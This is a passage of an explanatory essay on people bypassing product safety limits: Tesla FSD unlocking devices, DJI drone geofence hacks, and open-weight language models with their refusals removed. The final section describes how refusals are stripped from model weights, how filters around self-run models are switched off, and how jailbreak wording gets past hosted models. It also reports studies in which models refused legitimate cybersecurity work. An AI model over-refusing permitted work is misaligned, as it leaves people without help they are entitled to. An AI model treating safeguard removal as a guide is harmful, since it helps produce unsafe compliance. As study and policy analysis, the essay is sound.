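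The law allows up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won, about $13,600. The maximum fine matches the extra price of an American-built car. A buyer who considered only money might have accepted that risk, particularly if detection seemed unlikely, but a possible prison term and the loss of the feature make unlocking it less attractive.

Remote disabling seems to have worked faster than police action. The Asia Business Daily's *Tesla's Unauthorized Full Self-Driving Activation Prompts Investigation Request* reports that attempts fell sharply in April, which the ministry credited to Tesla's deactivations. But the ministry had issued a warning about prison at almost the same time, which may also have contributed. The real fall may also have been smaller than reported, because police later found that some suspects had exchanged advice about keeping the car from recording what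 they did.

The Investor's industry sources thought Tesla's blocking software had only limited effect. Korean privacy law also restricts the authorities' access to data from individual cars, so the state depends heavily on Tesla to find offenders. Park concluded that investigations and remote blocking were not enough and called for new legislation.

Meanwhile, more owners gained legal access to FSD. In July Tesla released a version for American-built Model 3 and Model Y cars, according to Bizhankook's *Tesla FSD V14 Lite Launched in Korea… Is My Car Eligible?*. By November about 20% of South Korea's Teslas could use the feature legally, Kalmowitz (2026) reports in *Tesla Allegedly Misled Thousands Of South Korean Customers About 'Full Self-Driving'*. Most still could not, and a Korean consumer group accused Tesla of misleading advertising.

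### Whether the driving was legal

Legality, danger and ownership are separate questions, though owners, reporters and Tesla often argued about them as if they were one. An owner can be wrong about the law but right about being owed a refund, or the reverse.

In South Korea, the ministry says that switching on FSD without authorisation breaks two articles of the Motor Vehicle Management Act. Under Article 29, nobody may drive the car because it no longer meets safety standards. Article 35 forbids altering software in a way that could affect safe operation, which seems to cover the modification itself, even if nobody drives the car. Courts may still interpret the articles differently in the cases now with prosecutors.

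Approval of FSD in Europe varied by country. Hernas argues that using it on private roads was lawful, and he may be right, but a feature for city streets has little use there. Drivers who activated it on public roads before the national authority approved it were using a system their car had no approval for. Schock warns German owners that an unlocking device could also cause problems with the car's operating permit and insurance.

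Later approval does not make the earlier driving lawful. It also may not cover a modified car, because an authority approves the system as the manufacturer submitted it, without one of these devices attached.

### Whether it was dangerous

No public record links a crash to any of the devices. Schock reported no known accidents at the end of October, but he attributes this to the police in one place and to Electrek in another.

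The lack of crashes is weak evidence of safety because the cars have probably not driven far enough. If Hernas's 800 owners each drove 5,000 miles with the feature on, they would have covered four million miles altogether. American roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At ten times that rate, the modified cars would cause about half a death on average, so the most likely number of deaths would still be zero. Less serious crashes are more common, but an owner who faces prison or a refused insurance claim has good reason not to mention the device.

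Korean police argue that FSD activated without authorisation may misread the road or do something the driver does not intend. The crashes in fog that NHTSA is investigating suggest that this can also happen when use is authorised. So FSD may be unsafe even where it is approved or needs no approval.

Lack of approval also does not show that a self-driving feature is dangerous. In Korea, owners of American-built Model Ys have been able to use FSD since July, but using it in a Chinese-built Model Y is an offence. This difference comes from a trade agreement, not from a Korean test that found one car safer than the other. The two cars may still differ in equipment or software, and a device that sends unreviewed commands over a car's internal network adds risks of its own. Tesla says such a device could also give an attacker a way in.

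The better argument for the lock is that manufacturers should have to show that their product works before other road users are exposed to it, which is what an approval system requires. Signs, markings and driving habits vary between countries, so software that works in California may fail in Seoul or Warsaw. An owner who unlocks the feature skips that stage and exposes nearby pedestrians and motorists to the risk without their agreement.

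There is some evidence that the approval stage served a purpose in Europe. The European Commission wants safety-related changes to FSD before approving it across the EU, according to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026). Owners who unlocked FSD early were therefore probably running software that would have needed changes to get that approval. This doesn't mean that the lack of those changes would have caused crashes.

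### Whether Tesla may switch off what it sold

Hernas (2026) makes the fullest complaint in *Tesla Took What I Paid For*. He bought a new 2025 Model Y and paid €6,200 plus tax for the Full Self-Driving (FSD) package, which included features that already worked in Europe, such as stopping at red lights and stop signs. He also used a device that switched on full FSD in regions where Tesla had not yet enabled it.

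Hernas writes that on 8 April Tesla sent his car an update that recorded the package as never purchased. He lost the traffic-light feature as well as FSD. He removed the devices, and two Tesla service centres confirmed that the car was under warranty and that the features did not work, but refused to repair it. Tesla's app still listed the package as included. Hernas compares the device to custom wheels or new suspension, and asks whether drivers own their cars or only a licence to use them.

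His claim that the device is a diagnostic tool that modifies nothing is hard to accept, because by his own account it turned on a driving system that Tesla had kept off. It removed Tesla's limit even if it changed no part of the car. His complaint about the traffic-light feature is much stronger, because Tesla had sold it to him for use in Europe and he had used it there for months.

Tesla's only published explanation, given in its notices, is that it had detected an unauthorised device and had disabled functions as a precaution. Hernas says that the company has not answered his questions. Tesla could reasonably argue that when an unknown device is sending commands inside a car, the company cannot be sure which functions remain reliable, so the cautious response is to turn off everything above the basic level. In South Korea, the deactivations also followed the car industry's cybersecurity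 rules, so Tesla was not acting purely on its own initiative.

That defence justifies disabling the features while the device is connected, but it is weaker once the owner has removed the device and a service centre has inspected the car. By then a permanent ban mainly punishes the owner and deters others. Tesla may have good reasons to want deterrence, but in these cases it also decided who was guilty and chose the penalty, and owners describe no effective way to appeal. A refund for the lost features would have resolved much of the complaint without putting an unapproved system back on the road.

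Electrek considers the crackdown justified on safety grounds but is uneasy that Tesla can wake a parked car, inspect its software and remove a paid feature without asking. It also accuses Tesla of a double standard, because Elon Musk had promoted videos by an enthusiast who, Electrek says, was evidently using a device to suppress the car's attention warnings. If he was, Tesla punished users for a removal that put it at odds with regulators after tolerating one that helped to sell FSD.

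### Approval arrives in Europe

The Netherlands approved the system in April, within weeks of the crackdown, and nearly a dozen countries followed (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*). Italy's endorsement in November brought Tesla's support to 12 of the 27 member states, three short of the number it needs (Prior, 2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*). The states in favour must also represent at least 65% of the EU's population, so the largest countries have a great deal of influence. Germany's transport minister backed quick approval in October, and on 4 December *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that France would vote in favour.

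As of 5 December, the responsible committee had discussed the system twice without voting, and its next meeting had been postponed from 1 to 15 December. The European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026) says a vote may take place then. China has allowed FSD on a limited basis since earlier in the year, and Musk expects wider clearance there in December too, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Expects Tesla FSD Approvals in the EU and China in December* (2026).

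Once a country approves the system, owners who have paid for it no longer need a device to unlock it. Those who have not paid might still use one, mainly to avoid the fee. Sales of the devices in newly approved countries could therefore help show how many buyers had only been waiting for permission, but nobody seems to have published these figures.

Approval changes little for owners Tesla has banned, unless the company reverses the ban. Hernas says that FSD is now legal where his car is registered and that Tesla is preventing him from using it.

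## Drone no-fly limits, from hacked firmware to the maker's withdrawal

Tesla kept its country lock and punished owners who got past it. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, also spent years trying to stop customers from bypassing its no-fly zones. It then replaced the locks with warnings, first in parts of Europe in 2024 and a year later in the United States.

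### A map that stands in for the law

A geofenced drone finds its position by GPS and compares it with a map of no-fly zones, as Leswing (2015) explains in *Why Your Drone Can’t Fly Near Airports Anymore*. A DJI drone would not take off inside a locked zone. If it reached the edge of a zone in flight, it slowed and hovered. If it got inside, it landed by itself, and the pilot could only move it sideways on the way down, according to Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*.

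Whether a drone may lawfully fly somewhere depends on the place, the date, the height and any permission the pilot has obtained. DJI's map left some of this out, so it blocked some lawful flights and allowed some unlawful ones.

DJI's geofencing blocked flights that the authorities allowed. American pilots can get instant, automated clearance for some airspace near airports, but in DJI's most restricted zones the drone stayed locked until the company had approved the flight too. DJI later acknowledged that its airport zones, which followed an international template, did not always match the official American data.

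The map could also miss temporary flight bans, such as those around wildfires, because the drone received them only if it had an internet connection before take-off. The height limit was also loose. American drones must generally stay below 400 feet, but *Russian Drone Mod Jailbreaks DJI Safety Feature* (Reagan, 2017) describes modifications that let DJI drones climb above 500 metres. If 500 metres was the standard cap, an unmodified drone could reach four times the legal height.

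DJI introduced no-fly zones in 2013 and expanded them after one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds in January 2015. Kedmey (2015) reported that DJI had promised an update that would stop its drones from flying within 15.5 miles of central Washington and keep them away from more than 10,000 airports. In November 2015 DJI added temporary restrictions and self-authorisation, which let owners who had verified an account with a phone number and a credit card unlock some zones without waiting for DJI.

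American law did not require any of this. Senator Chuck Schumer had proposed requiring geofencing in every drone sold in the country, but the bill stalled. A lawyer who spoke to Leswing thought that voluntary action might persuade legislators to hold off, so DJI had a business reason for the locks as well as a safety one.

### The trade in modifications

In May 2017 DJI announced that owners who installed its next firmware, the software built into the drone, would have to activate the drone online. An unactivated drone would not send live video and would fly no more than 50 metres away and 30 metres up. By June, sellers were charging a few hundred dollars for software and hardware that removed the no-fly zones and height limits, and hobbyists were sharing their own versions.

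Murison (2017), in *DJI, Hackers, Conspiracy Theories and the Geofencing Controversy*, found two groups among DJI's unhappy customers. Some thought that a company should not regulate a product it had already sold, and that obeying aviation law was a matter between the pilot and the government. The factory surveys could hardly detect this belief in ownership. Others were commercial pilots whose drones would not fly on jobs, sometimes in front of clients. There were also reports of people with modified drones competing to take photographs from the greatest height, which a better map would not have discouraged.

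Kevin Finisterre, a security consultant who had found one of the weaknesses, told Murison that he had permission to fly in his local no-fly zone but that DJI still restricted his flights. Pilots like him complained that the company's forms didn't work or that replies took weeks. Brendan Schulman, then DJI's head of policy, answered that verified users could unlock many zones immediately and that the company handled requests for the most sensitive ones in a few days. He added that a fire department could have its whole area unlocked in advance. Even a few days is a long wait for a pilot who already has official clearance and a client. A seller told Reagan that police and fire services had also asked for modifications, but gave no numbers.

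Bad data could also make the limit dangerous. In Drone U's *Why Safe Pilots Hack Their Drones* (2020), a certified pilot says his drone began to land by itself while he was filming an event centre in Colorado. The app had placed it inside a temporary restriction that was really about 45 miles away. He steered it into tall grass with nobody nearby, but a landing like that above a crowd could have hurt someone. Drone U had a reason to recommend modifications, because it had a commercial tie to a company that sold them. Removing the check would also have removed correct alerts, though the pilot told readers to check the airspace before every flight.

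At least one person was injured after a geofence interfered with a flight. Niles's *NTSB Investigating Drone Pilot Injury* reports that in May 2021 a pilot in Georgia was demonstrating a DJI drone in a car park beside a county jail. The drone stopped about seven feet above a vehicle and ignored a command to land. The pilot tried to pull out its batteries while it hovered, and a propeller damaged tendons and nerves in his hand. He had missed the warnings on his controller and learned about the jail's restricted zone only when he spoke to an investigator. The drone would have landed without the lock, but a clearer message would also have prevented the injury.

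DJI responded to the modifications by releasing a firmware update, removing the vulnerable versions from its servers, and warning that its warranty would not cover damage caused by modifications. Finisterre called this an arms race with the company's own customers. The update fixed particular weaknesses but did not speed up approvals, and sellers were still offering modifications in 2020.

### The flight over Vandenberg

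The best-documented case of a removed drone limit is a flight over Vandenberg Space Force Base in California on 30 November 2024, the day a rocket launched an American intelligence satellite from the base. The base's detection systems tracked a drone that flew for nearly an hour and climbed almost a mile, according to the Justice Department's *Northern California Man Arrested for Allegedly Flying Drone Over and Photographing Vandenberg* (2024). Security staff found the pilot at the park where the drone had taken off, with the drone inside his jacket.

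Accounts differ on which limits he had removed. An affidavit quoted by KEYT (2024) describes software that bypassed the no-fly zones. Brading's Air Force account, *Chinese national sentenced following drone flight during restricted launch*, mentions only the altitude limits. Both may be right. The drone flew almost a mile high, about three times the apparent standard cap.

The pilot knew that restrictions existed, since he had searched online for the base's drone rules about a month earlier. Santa Barbara Independent reports that Shanghai authorities had previously fined him for flying near a government building with bypass software he had downloaded in 2019. His messages suggest that he enjoyed the height for its own sake. He sent someone pictures reportedly taken from 1,800 and 8,000 feet and boasted of having hacked the drone, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). A faster approval process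 would not have satisfied him, and an on-screen warning would probably not have stopped him.

In March 2025 he pleaded guilty to violating restricted airspace, and the court sentenced him to four months, which he had already served. Under the plea deal, prosecutors dropped a charge of failing to register the drone. Neither charge concerned the software. The flight injured nobody. Officials called it a threat to national security, and investigators found aerial photographs of the base on his devices, but prosecutors did not charge him with spying.

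### The collision over Los Angeles

Less than six weeks later, on 9 January 2025, a drone hit a Canadian water-dropping plane that was fighting the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. The drone's pilot had launched it from the top of a car park in Santa Monica, flown it more than a mile and a half towards the fire and lost sight of it. The drone made a hole of about three by six inches in the left wing of the plane, which had two crew members on board, according to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025). The plane landed safely.

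All aerial firefighting stopped for 30 minutes, and the damaged plane was out of service for four days. The judge sentenced the drone pilot to 14 days in prison, a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution. His lawyer said he had wanted to see whether a friend's house had burned down, as Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025) reports.

There is no evidence linking this collision to modified drones. DJI's removal of its locks could not have contributed, because the change took effect in the United States on 13 January, four days after the crash.

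The Justice Department did not mention altered software in its account of the plea agreement. There was probably none to report, since one of the prosecutors had also worked on the Vandenberg case, where the department did describe the hacking. According to Patten (2025), the pilot's lawyers blamed a failure of the drone's "geofencing safeguard feature". Defendants have an obvious reason to blame the machine, but this claim would have been risky if the drone had been modified, because the FBI had recovered the wreckage.

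The aviation authority had banned drone flights near the fires, but the ban was temporary, and the drone may not have downloaded it before take-off. Nobody has published proof of this. If his lawyers were right that he relied on the geofence, the limit may have given him false confidence. Even so, he could tell without a map that he was flying the drone towards a wildfire and could no longer see it.

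### DJI gives up its locks

The change began in January 2024 in the United Kingdom and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the United States and the remaining EU countries in January 2025. In its American announcement, DJI (2025) said its apps would show official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The former no-fly zones became "enhanced warning zones", where the pilot receives an alert and decides whether to continue. DJI said this was consistent with the principle that the operator bears final responsibility.

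Flying past such an alert does not count as removing a limit, so the change reduces removals without necessarily reducing dangerous flights. It also takes away the main reason licensed pilots gave for modifying their drones. The announcement included no change to the height cap, which the Vandenberg pilot had overridden.

Adam Welsh, by then DJI's head of global policy, also gave practical reasons. About half of the urban area in the United States lies in controlled airspace, so even a roof inspection could need approval from the FAA and then from DJI. The company had staff handling unlock requests around the clock, though it denied that saving money was a main consideration. Another DJI official described a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather, when there was no time to request permission. DroneXL (2025) reports that the company knew of no documented death caused by such a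 delay.

Welsh also argued that geofencing "was never going to stop a bad actor". The Vandenberg flight supports him, but the strongest argument for the locks is that they stop careless pilots. A former member of a counter-drone team recalled in Commercial UAV News that the team had dozens of times detected someone in restricted airspace switching a DJI drone off and on, apparently puzzled that the motors would not start. The delay gave police time to find and educate the pilot before takeoff. The writer expected more incidents once the locks were gone.

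Schulman, who had defended the system in 2017 and had since left the company, also objected. According to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*, he said years of substantial evidence showed that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He warned that the change could have an enormous effect on pilots who knew little about airspace. In NBC 7 San Diego's *Drone company's software will no longer stop flights over wildfires*, a San Diego lawyer called it inexcusable to have the technology to stop flights over wildfires and choose not to use it.

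Welsh's comparison of drones with Cessnas, which also do not stop their pilots from entering restricted airspace, does not answer Schulman's worry about inexperienced pilots. A Cessna pilot has trained for a licence and will be on board if something goes wrong, while someone who bought a drone last week may have no training and will be on the ground. DJI argues more convincingly that no regulator had made geofencing compulsory in more than a decade. Geofencing was the company's own safety measure, which it was free to withdraw.

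### What the law requires instead

European Union product rules require most new consumer drones above 250 grams to have geo-awareness, which means they can load current data on restricted zones and warn the pilot when they may be about to enter one. Manufacturers may add a lock that keeps the drone out of these zones, but they don't have to. DJI's new system works much as the rules require, and the company introduced it first in countries whose official zone maps met the technical standards.

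The American remote identification rule aids enforcement by requiring a drone to broadcast its identity, its position and the location of its controller or take-off point, so that police can find the pilot. DJI compares it to a number plate. The requirement took full effect in early 2024, and DJI told Hunterbrook Media that the rule gave the authorities the tools they needed. The FAA does not require geofencing.

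Geo-awareness is more useful for pilots who do not know about a restriction, and remote identification is more useful for those who might obey if they thought they were likely to be caught. European rules also require remote identification on many drones, so a European pilot may be both warned and traceable. Neither measure prevents a drone from taking off, and someone willing to alter its firmware may also be willing to disable the identification broadcast. The counter-drone writer advised against relying on remote identification alone, because of its technical limits and because many owners of older drones probably would not comply.

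The drone that hit the firefighting plane was a DJI Mini 3 Pro, which weighs just under 250 grams as sold. European rules do not generally require geo-awareness on a drone that light, and American hobbyists can fly one without broadcasting an ID.

The authorities have other ways to find drones. *World Cup Matches Contend With Hundreds of Rogue Drones, Officials Say* (Daleo, 2026) reports that federal air marshals had seized more than 300 drones during World Cup events by 23 June 2026. Such teams can protect a stadium for an afternoon, whereas DJI's locks worked at thousands of airports at almost no cost to the public.

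### What the sighting counts can show

DJI said in January 2025 that the European change had brought "no evidence of increased risk", but gave no figures. The FAA has published counts of drone sightings near American airports since late 2019, so the counts cover the periods before and after the change.

According to the FAA's *Drone Sightings Near Airports*, a sighting is a report from a pilot, a member of the public or the police. It does not confirm that a drone was present. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office called the accuracy and completeness of the FAA's safety data on small drones "questionable", according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Report Questions Drone Safety Data* (2018). In June 2026 an airline crew reported a possible drone near Newark, but the FAA found no evidence of an unauthorised one. Three days later a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone on the way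 into New York's JFK airport, but inspectors found no damage to the plane.

The season matters as well. Khan (2026), in *America has a drone problem. Can its defenses keep up?*, treats a near doubling of sightings between the first and second quarters of 2026 as a sign of a national security crisis. But the quarterly figures in Magill (2026), in *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*, show that the second quarter of 2025 was just as busy. Together with the annual total in ABC7 New York's *7 On Your Side investigates increase in drone sightings near NYC airports* (2026), they give this picture:

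| Reported sightings near US airports | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 406 (annual total minus the other quarters) | 320 |
| April to June | 617 | 601 |
| July to September | 532 | |
| October to December | 304 | |

Sightings rose by 11% in 2025, from 1,674 to 1,859, then fell by about 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the same months a year earlier. If the locks had been preventing a large number of careless flights near airports, the rise should have been larger and lasted longer. A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed in these figures. The reports don't reliably identify a drone's make, let alone whether its owner had modified it.

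Other things changed at about the same time. In late 2024 Americans reported more than 5,000 supposed drones to the authorities within weeks. Many were probably planes, satellites or planets, and people report more when they are watching the sky. Import restrictions reportedly kept one of DJI's newest models out of the United States. The locks also did not all disappear on one day, because owners had to accept the update before the new zones appeared.

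Collisions are better evidence than sightings, but they are rare. The FAA counts at least 17 confirmed or probable drone collisions that caused significant damage to planes, helicopters or balloons between 2017 and April 2026. That is fewer than two a year, far too few to show the effect of one company's decision.

DJI removed its no-fly locks in Germany a year before it did so in the United States. *Mehr Drohnensichtungen an deutschen Flughäfen* (2026) reports 166 drone sightings at Germany's 15 international airports in the first half of 2026, up from 101 a year earlier. Both periods came after DJI's change, so the increase is weak evidence of its effect. German police also suspect that some flights are part of foreign espionage or sabotage, which the locks would probably not have prevented. *2026 schon 145 unerlaubte Drohneneinflüge* (2026) reports that Saxony set up a special unit for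 such cases in September 2025.

*Busy airspace* (Avitt, 2026) reports that the US Forest Service counted 218 drone sightings over active fires in 2025, compared with 125 in the previous seven years combined. But 184 of the 218 were at the two big Los Angeles fires, where a team with detection equipment recorded 49 detections and intercepts in a single day. NBC 7 San Diego reported that 168 incursions at the Los Angeles fires took place before DJI dropped its locks. The 34 sightings at other fires are nearly double the earlier average of about 18 a year. DJI's change, a bad fire season or closer watching could explain that increase.

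## Open-weight language models with their refusals removed

DJI could turn its locks into warnings because drone owners kept installing its updates. A developer that publishes an AI model for anyone to download can't change the copies people already have, so if users remove the model's limits, the developer can't restore them.

### Why the user can change a refusal

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to work out what text should come next. Developers of hosted models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, keep the weights on their own computers, so users can only send requests and receive answers. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, this lets people with few resources build on systems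 that can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. They can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and keep sensitive data on their own machines.

Developers train a language model first on an enormous amount of text, then on example conversations that show it how to respond. Eric Hartford explains in *Uncensored Models* (2023) that when some of these examples contain refusals, the model learns when to refuse and how to word it. Hartford makes uncensored models, which are open-weight models that someone has changed so that they no longer refuse. Many of the open models he discussed had been trained on answers written by ChatGPT, so they had picked up OpenAI's idea of what to refuse even though OpenAI had not made them.

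This training stores the tendency to refuse in the same weights as the ability to write French or fix a program, so there is no separate list of forbidden subjects that a developer could lock. Anyone who has the weights can change that tendency without the developer's permission, by retraining the model or editing the weights. By contrast, an insulin pump's own maximum still applies after users change the program, because it is outside the part they rewrite.

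Developers can also put filters around a model to check requests and answers. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model themselves can easily switch such filters off. They add that enough retraining can undo the safeguards in any model, so developers can at most make removing them laborious.

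People also get past the refusals of hosted models by wording a request cleverly. This is like nudging a Tesla's steering wheel with a knee, since the trick has to work each time and the developer may fix the weakness. Changing a model's weights is more like attaching a weight to the steering wheel, except that copying a file costs almost nothing, so one person can remove the refusals and thousands can download the result. Most people who use uncensored models have probably never altered one, but they have still removed a safety limit in the broad sense by deliberately choosing a copy in which it no longer works.

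The altered models still refuse some requests. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) put 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. An AI model graded the answers, and its verdicts on compliance matched Sokhansanj's own in 99.7% of a sample of 300. Nonsensical answers counted as refusals, so the altered models may have refused fewer than 20% of the requests. The selection favoured large, recent models, so the average may not hold for the thousands of untested altered models.

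### How many there are

In September 2026 the AI security firm 10a Labs published a detailed count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). Its researchers searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, for 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones. They also went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published there. This gave them 17,727 candidates dating from January 2024 to early March 2026, which they had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, sort into categories:

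| GPT-5's classification | Entries |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored model | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copy of an uncensored model | 8,164 |
| Merge of several models | 547 |
| Malicious dataset | 178 |
| False match | 5,367 |

An "original" here is a model whose refusals somebody has deliberately weakened or removed. A repackaged copy is usually a compressed version that fits on an ordinary computer. There were about 2.4 copies for each original on average, but the number varied widely. Other people made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9.

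Three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of them takes requests from the public and has about 3,000 discussions. Another converts models of every kind, and the uncensored ones are incidental. The removal of refusals is spread across many more accounts. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 that do it, and 61% of them had published only one original.

In late 2025 somebody released a tool that automated the work, and production rose sharply. Producers had published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half. Slightly more than half of the new models were labelled as the tool's output. The rest, about 150 a month, were still well above the old rate, so automation may not explain the whole increase. But about a fifth of all the originals carried no sign of how their makers had altered them, and some of those may have come from the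 tool.

These figures count entries on a website, so they are a poor guide to how many people use the models. An entry may be an experiment that its maker abandoned the same day. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure how often it was wrong. The figures also leave out private copies and other model-sharing sites, including Chinese ones. Still, other counts point to growth. An NPR report, WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that people had altered by one method, compared with about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports over 6,500 in July 2026, based on a slightly wider set of labels. All of these counts depend on how uploaders describe their models.

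Downloads come a little closer to measuring use. Sokhansanj found 8,608 relevant entries up to September 2025, with a combined 43.1 million recorded downloads. That was slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular unaltered model, and the entries made up less than half a percent of everything on the site. Download counts can also exceed the number of users, because someone who rents a new computer for each session may download the same model every time. The search terms included "roleplay", so the total may also count models with their refusals intact.

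10a Labs also searched GitHub for software built on uncensored models. Among 44,705 candidates, it identified 1,643 applications that used such a model, recommended one or had one as the default. General chatbots made up 37% of these applications, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing software made up 16% each. The study classes 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

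That leaves none in a harmless category. "Ambiguous" means an application could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, which is true of almost any program that summarises documents. "Malicious" covers hacking, fraud, malware and content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, which might include some explicit fiction. The whole collection contained 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators. Even if all of these were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 must have been neither cybersecurity tools nor malware generators.

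Most of the applications also seem to be obscure. GitHub users can mark a project they like with a star, and the 1,643 applications averaged about seven stars each. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. That rise began before the tool came out, and 10a Labs links it to uncensored models becoming easier to install. Programmers apparently cared less about having more altered models than about having a few convenient ones.

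### The reasons users give

In a 2023 essay, Hartford gave an early public defence of uncensored models. He thought refusals were sensible for a chatbot open to the public, and noted that they protect the company legally and politically, but he objected to having them in a model that runs on his own machine. He argued that American popular culture is not the only culture, and that every group should be able to have a model that reflects its values. He also argued that refusals interfere with lawful uses, such as writing novels with murderers in them, erotic role-play and asking questions out of curiosity. Finally, he said that developers who want to build in their own values need to start from a model without someone else's.

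His most direct argument was about ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He compared the model to a toaster, a knife and a car, though the car is an awkward example because carmakers build in so many limits. Few people have made the ownership argument so plainly, and people who built their own insulin systems rarely mentioned it.

In the comments, one reader asked him how he could recognise a "biased" answer and remove it without adding a bias of his own. Another dismissed the whole argument as cover for wanting erotic role-play.

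Companies have removed restrictions too. In February 2025 Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer political questions. The company had identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*. Perplexity wrote in a blog post quoted by eWeek that it could not use the model's reasoning abilities without reducing its bias and censorship. The restriction kept the company from answering customers' questions about China, which a search service has to do to be useful.

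Perplexity says that it tested *R1 1776* on more than 1,000 examples covering sensitive subjects, and that the model reasoned about as well as the original. These are the company's tests of its own product. The restriction Perplexity removed was also probably not a safety limit. A rule against discussing politically awkward events mainly protects a government from criticism and the developer from that government, though Chinese officials might well describe it as preventing harm. The case shows that developers in different countries use training to enforce very different ideas of what a model should not say.

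Individual users talk more about fiction and privacy. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from a large online forum for people who run open models on their own computers. Members called the safety filters of hosted models "paternalistic", and one compared a restricted model to a dull knife. They used uncensored models for horror stories and erotic role-play, which some defended as safer than conventional pornography. The study does not report how many members held each view, and it drew on the threads with the most comments, which may favour people with strong opinions.

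Many of the other reasons forum members gave have nothing to do with refusals. Members wanted to keep their code or personal data private, and one needed a local model to protect therapy patients' privacy. Another calculated that a large job would cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 through the cheapest online service. An unaltered open-weight model would meet all these needs.

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, found a similar mixture of motives among people who get past refusals with clever wording. Of the roughly 900 people who answered the question, about 14% had done it to explore what the chatbot could do, 13% for entertainment and 13% to get specific information. One respondent had been writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request.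 These people did not alter a model, and someone who tries a trick out of curiosity may have no interest in running an altered model at home.

### When a refusal blocks legitimate work

The clearest evidence that refusals obstruct legitimate work comes from computer security, where defenders have to discuss the same techniques as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from an American contest in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software. The study also counted vague answers that left out the useful details as refusals.

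The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the explanation from refused requests and tried again, the refusal rate for that set of tasks fell to 13.7%. The explanation itself therefore seems to have contributed to the refusals, although students may also have mentioned permission mainly when a request already looked suspicious. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as a trick, because attackers make them too.

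The same study weakens the case for uncensored models. The open-weight model in the test, with its refusals intact, turned down only 6.6% of the requests, while the strictest hosted model turned down 19.5%. Many defenders could probably avoid the problem by switching to a more permissive model.

In July 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a break-in to its own systems by attackers using autonomous AI. It had first tried hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the samples of attack code that the team had to submit. Running the open-weight model on its own machines also kept the attackers' data and the stolen passwords in-house, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the use of a Chinese model drew more attention than the news of the break-in. Hugging Face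 has a commercial interest in open models, but its account is specific and fits the contest results. The account does not mention removing any refusals.

Some security jobs may require more than a permissive model. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told NPR that models without safeguards can help catch criminals, and a terrorism researcher said that police might use one to simulate an attack. Criminals also want such models and have more reason than novelists to keep quiet about it, so public statements probably make the users look more innocent than they are. Others want to make money from the models. 10a Labs describes a commercial service that commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known producer and sells access to it.

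The developer of the automated removal tool gives a political reason in the NPR report carried by WYSU. The developer objects that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and fears that power will become permanently entrenched if only the powerful have unrestricted models. The developer told Stokel-Walker that an altered model is simply "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make the tool's method possible, said he felt "a bit torn" about such models.

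Removing a model's refusals usually changes much more than a novelist needs. Someone writing about a murderer needs a model that will describe violence in fiction, but the altered models in Sokhansanj's tests also complied far more often with requests that could lead to fraud, psychological manipulation or physical harm. The removal also affects refusals that might have protected the writer, for instance during a crisis.

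### How far users depend on the models

Most of these users depend on their uncensored model much less than a person with diabetes depends on an insulin program. If the model stopped working, they could download another or use a hosted model for any request it doesn't refuse. Many on the forum used both kinds. They complained that open models were hard to install, weaker in many languages and generally less capable, and they used hosted models for the most demanding work. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A smaller model that fits on a laptop is likely to be further behind.

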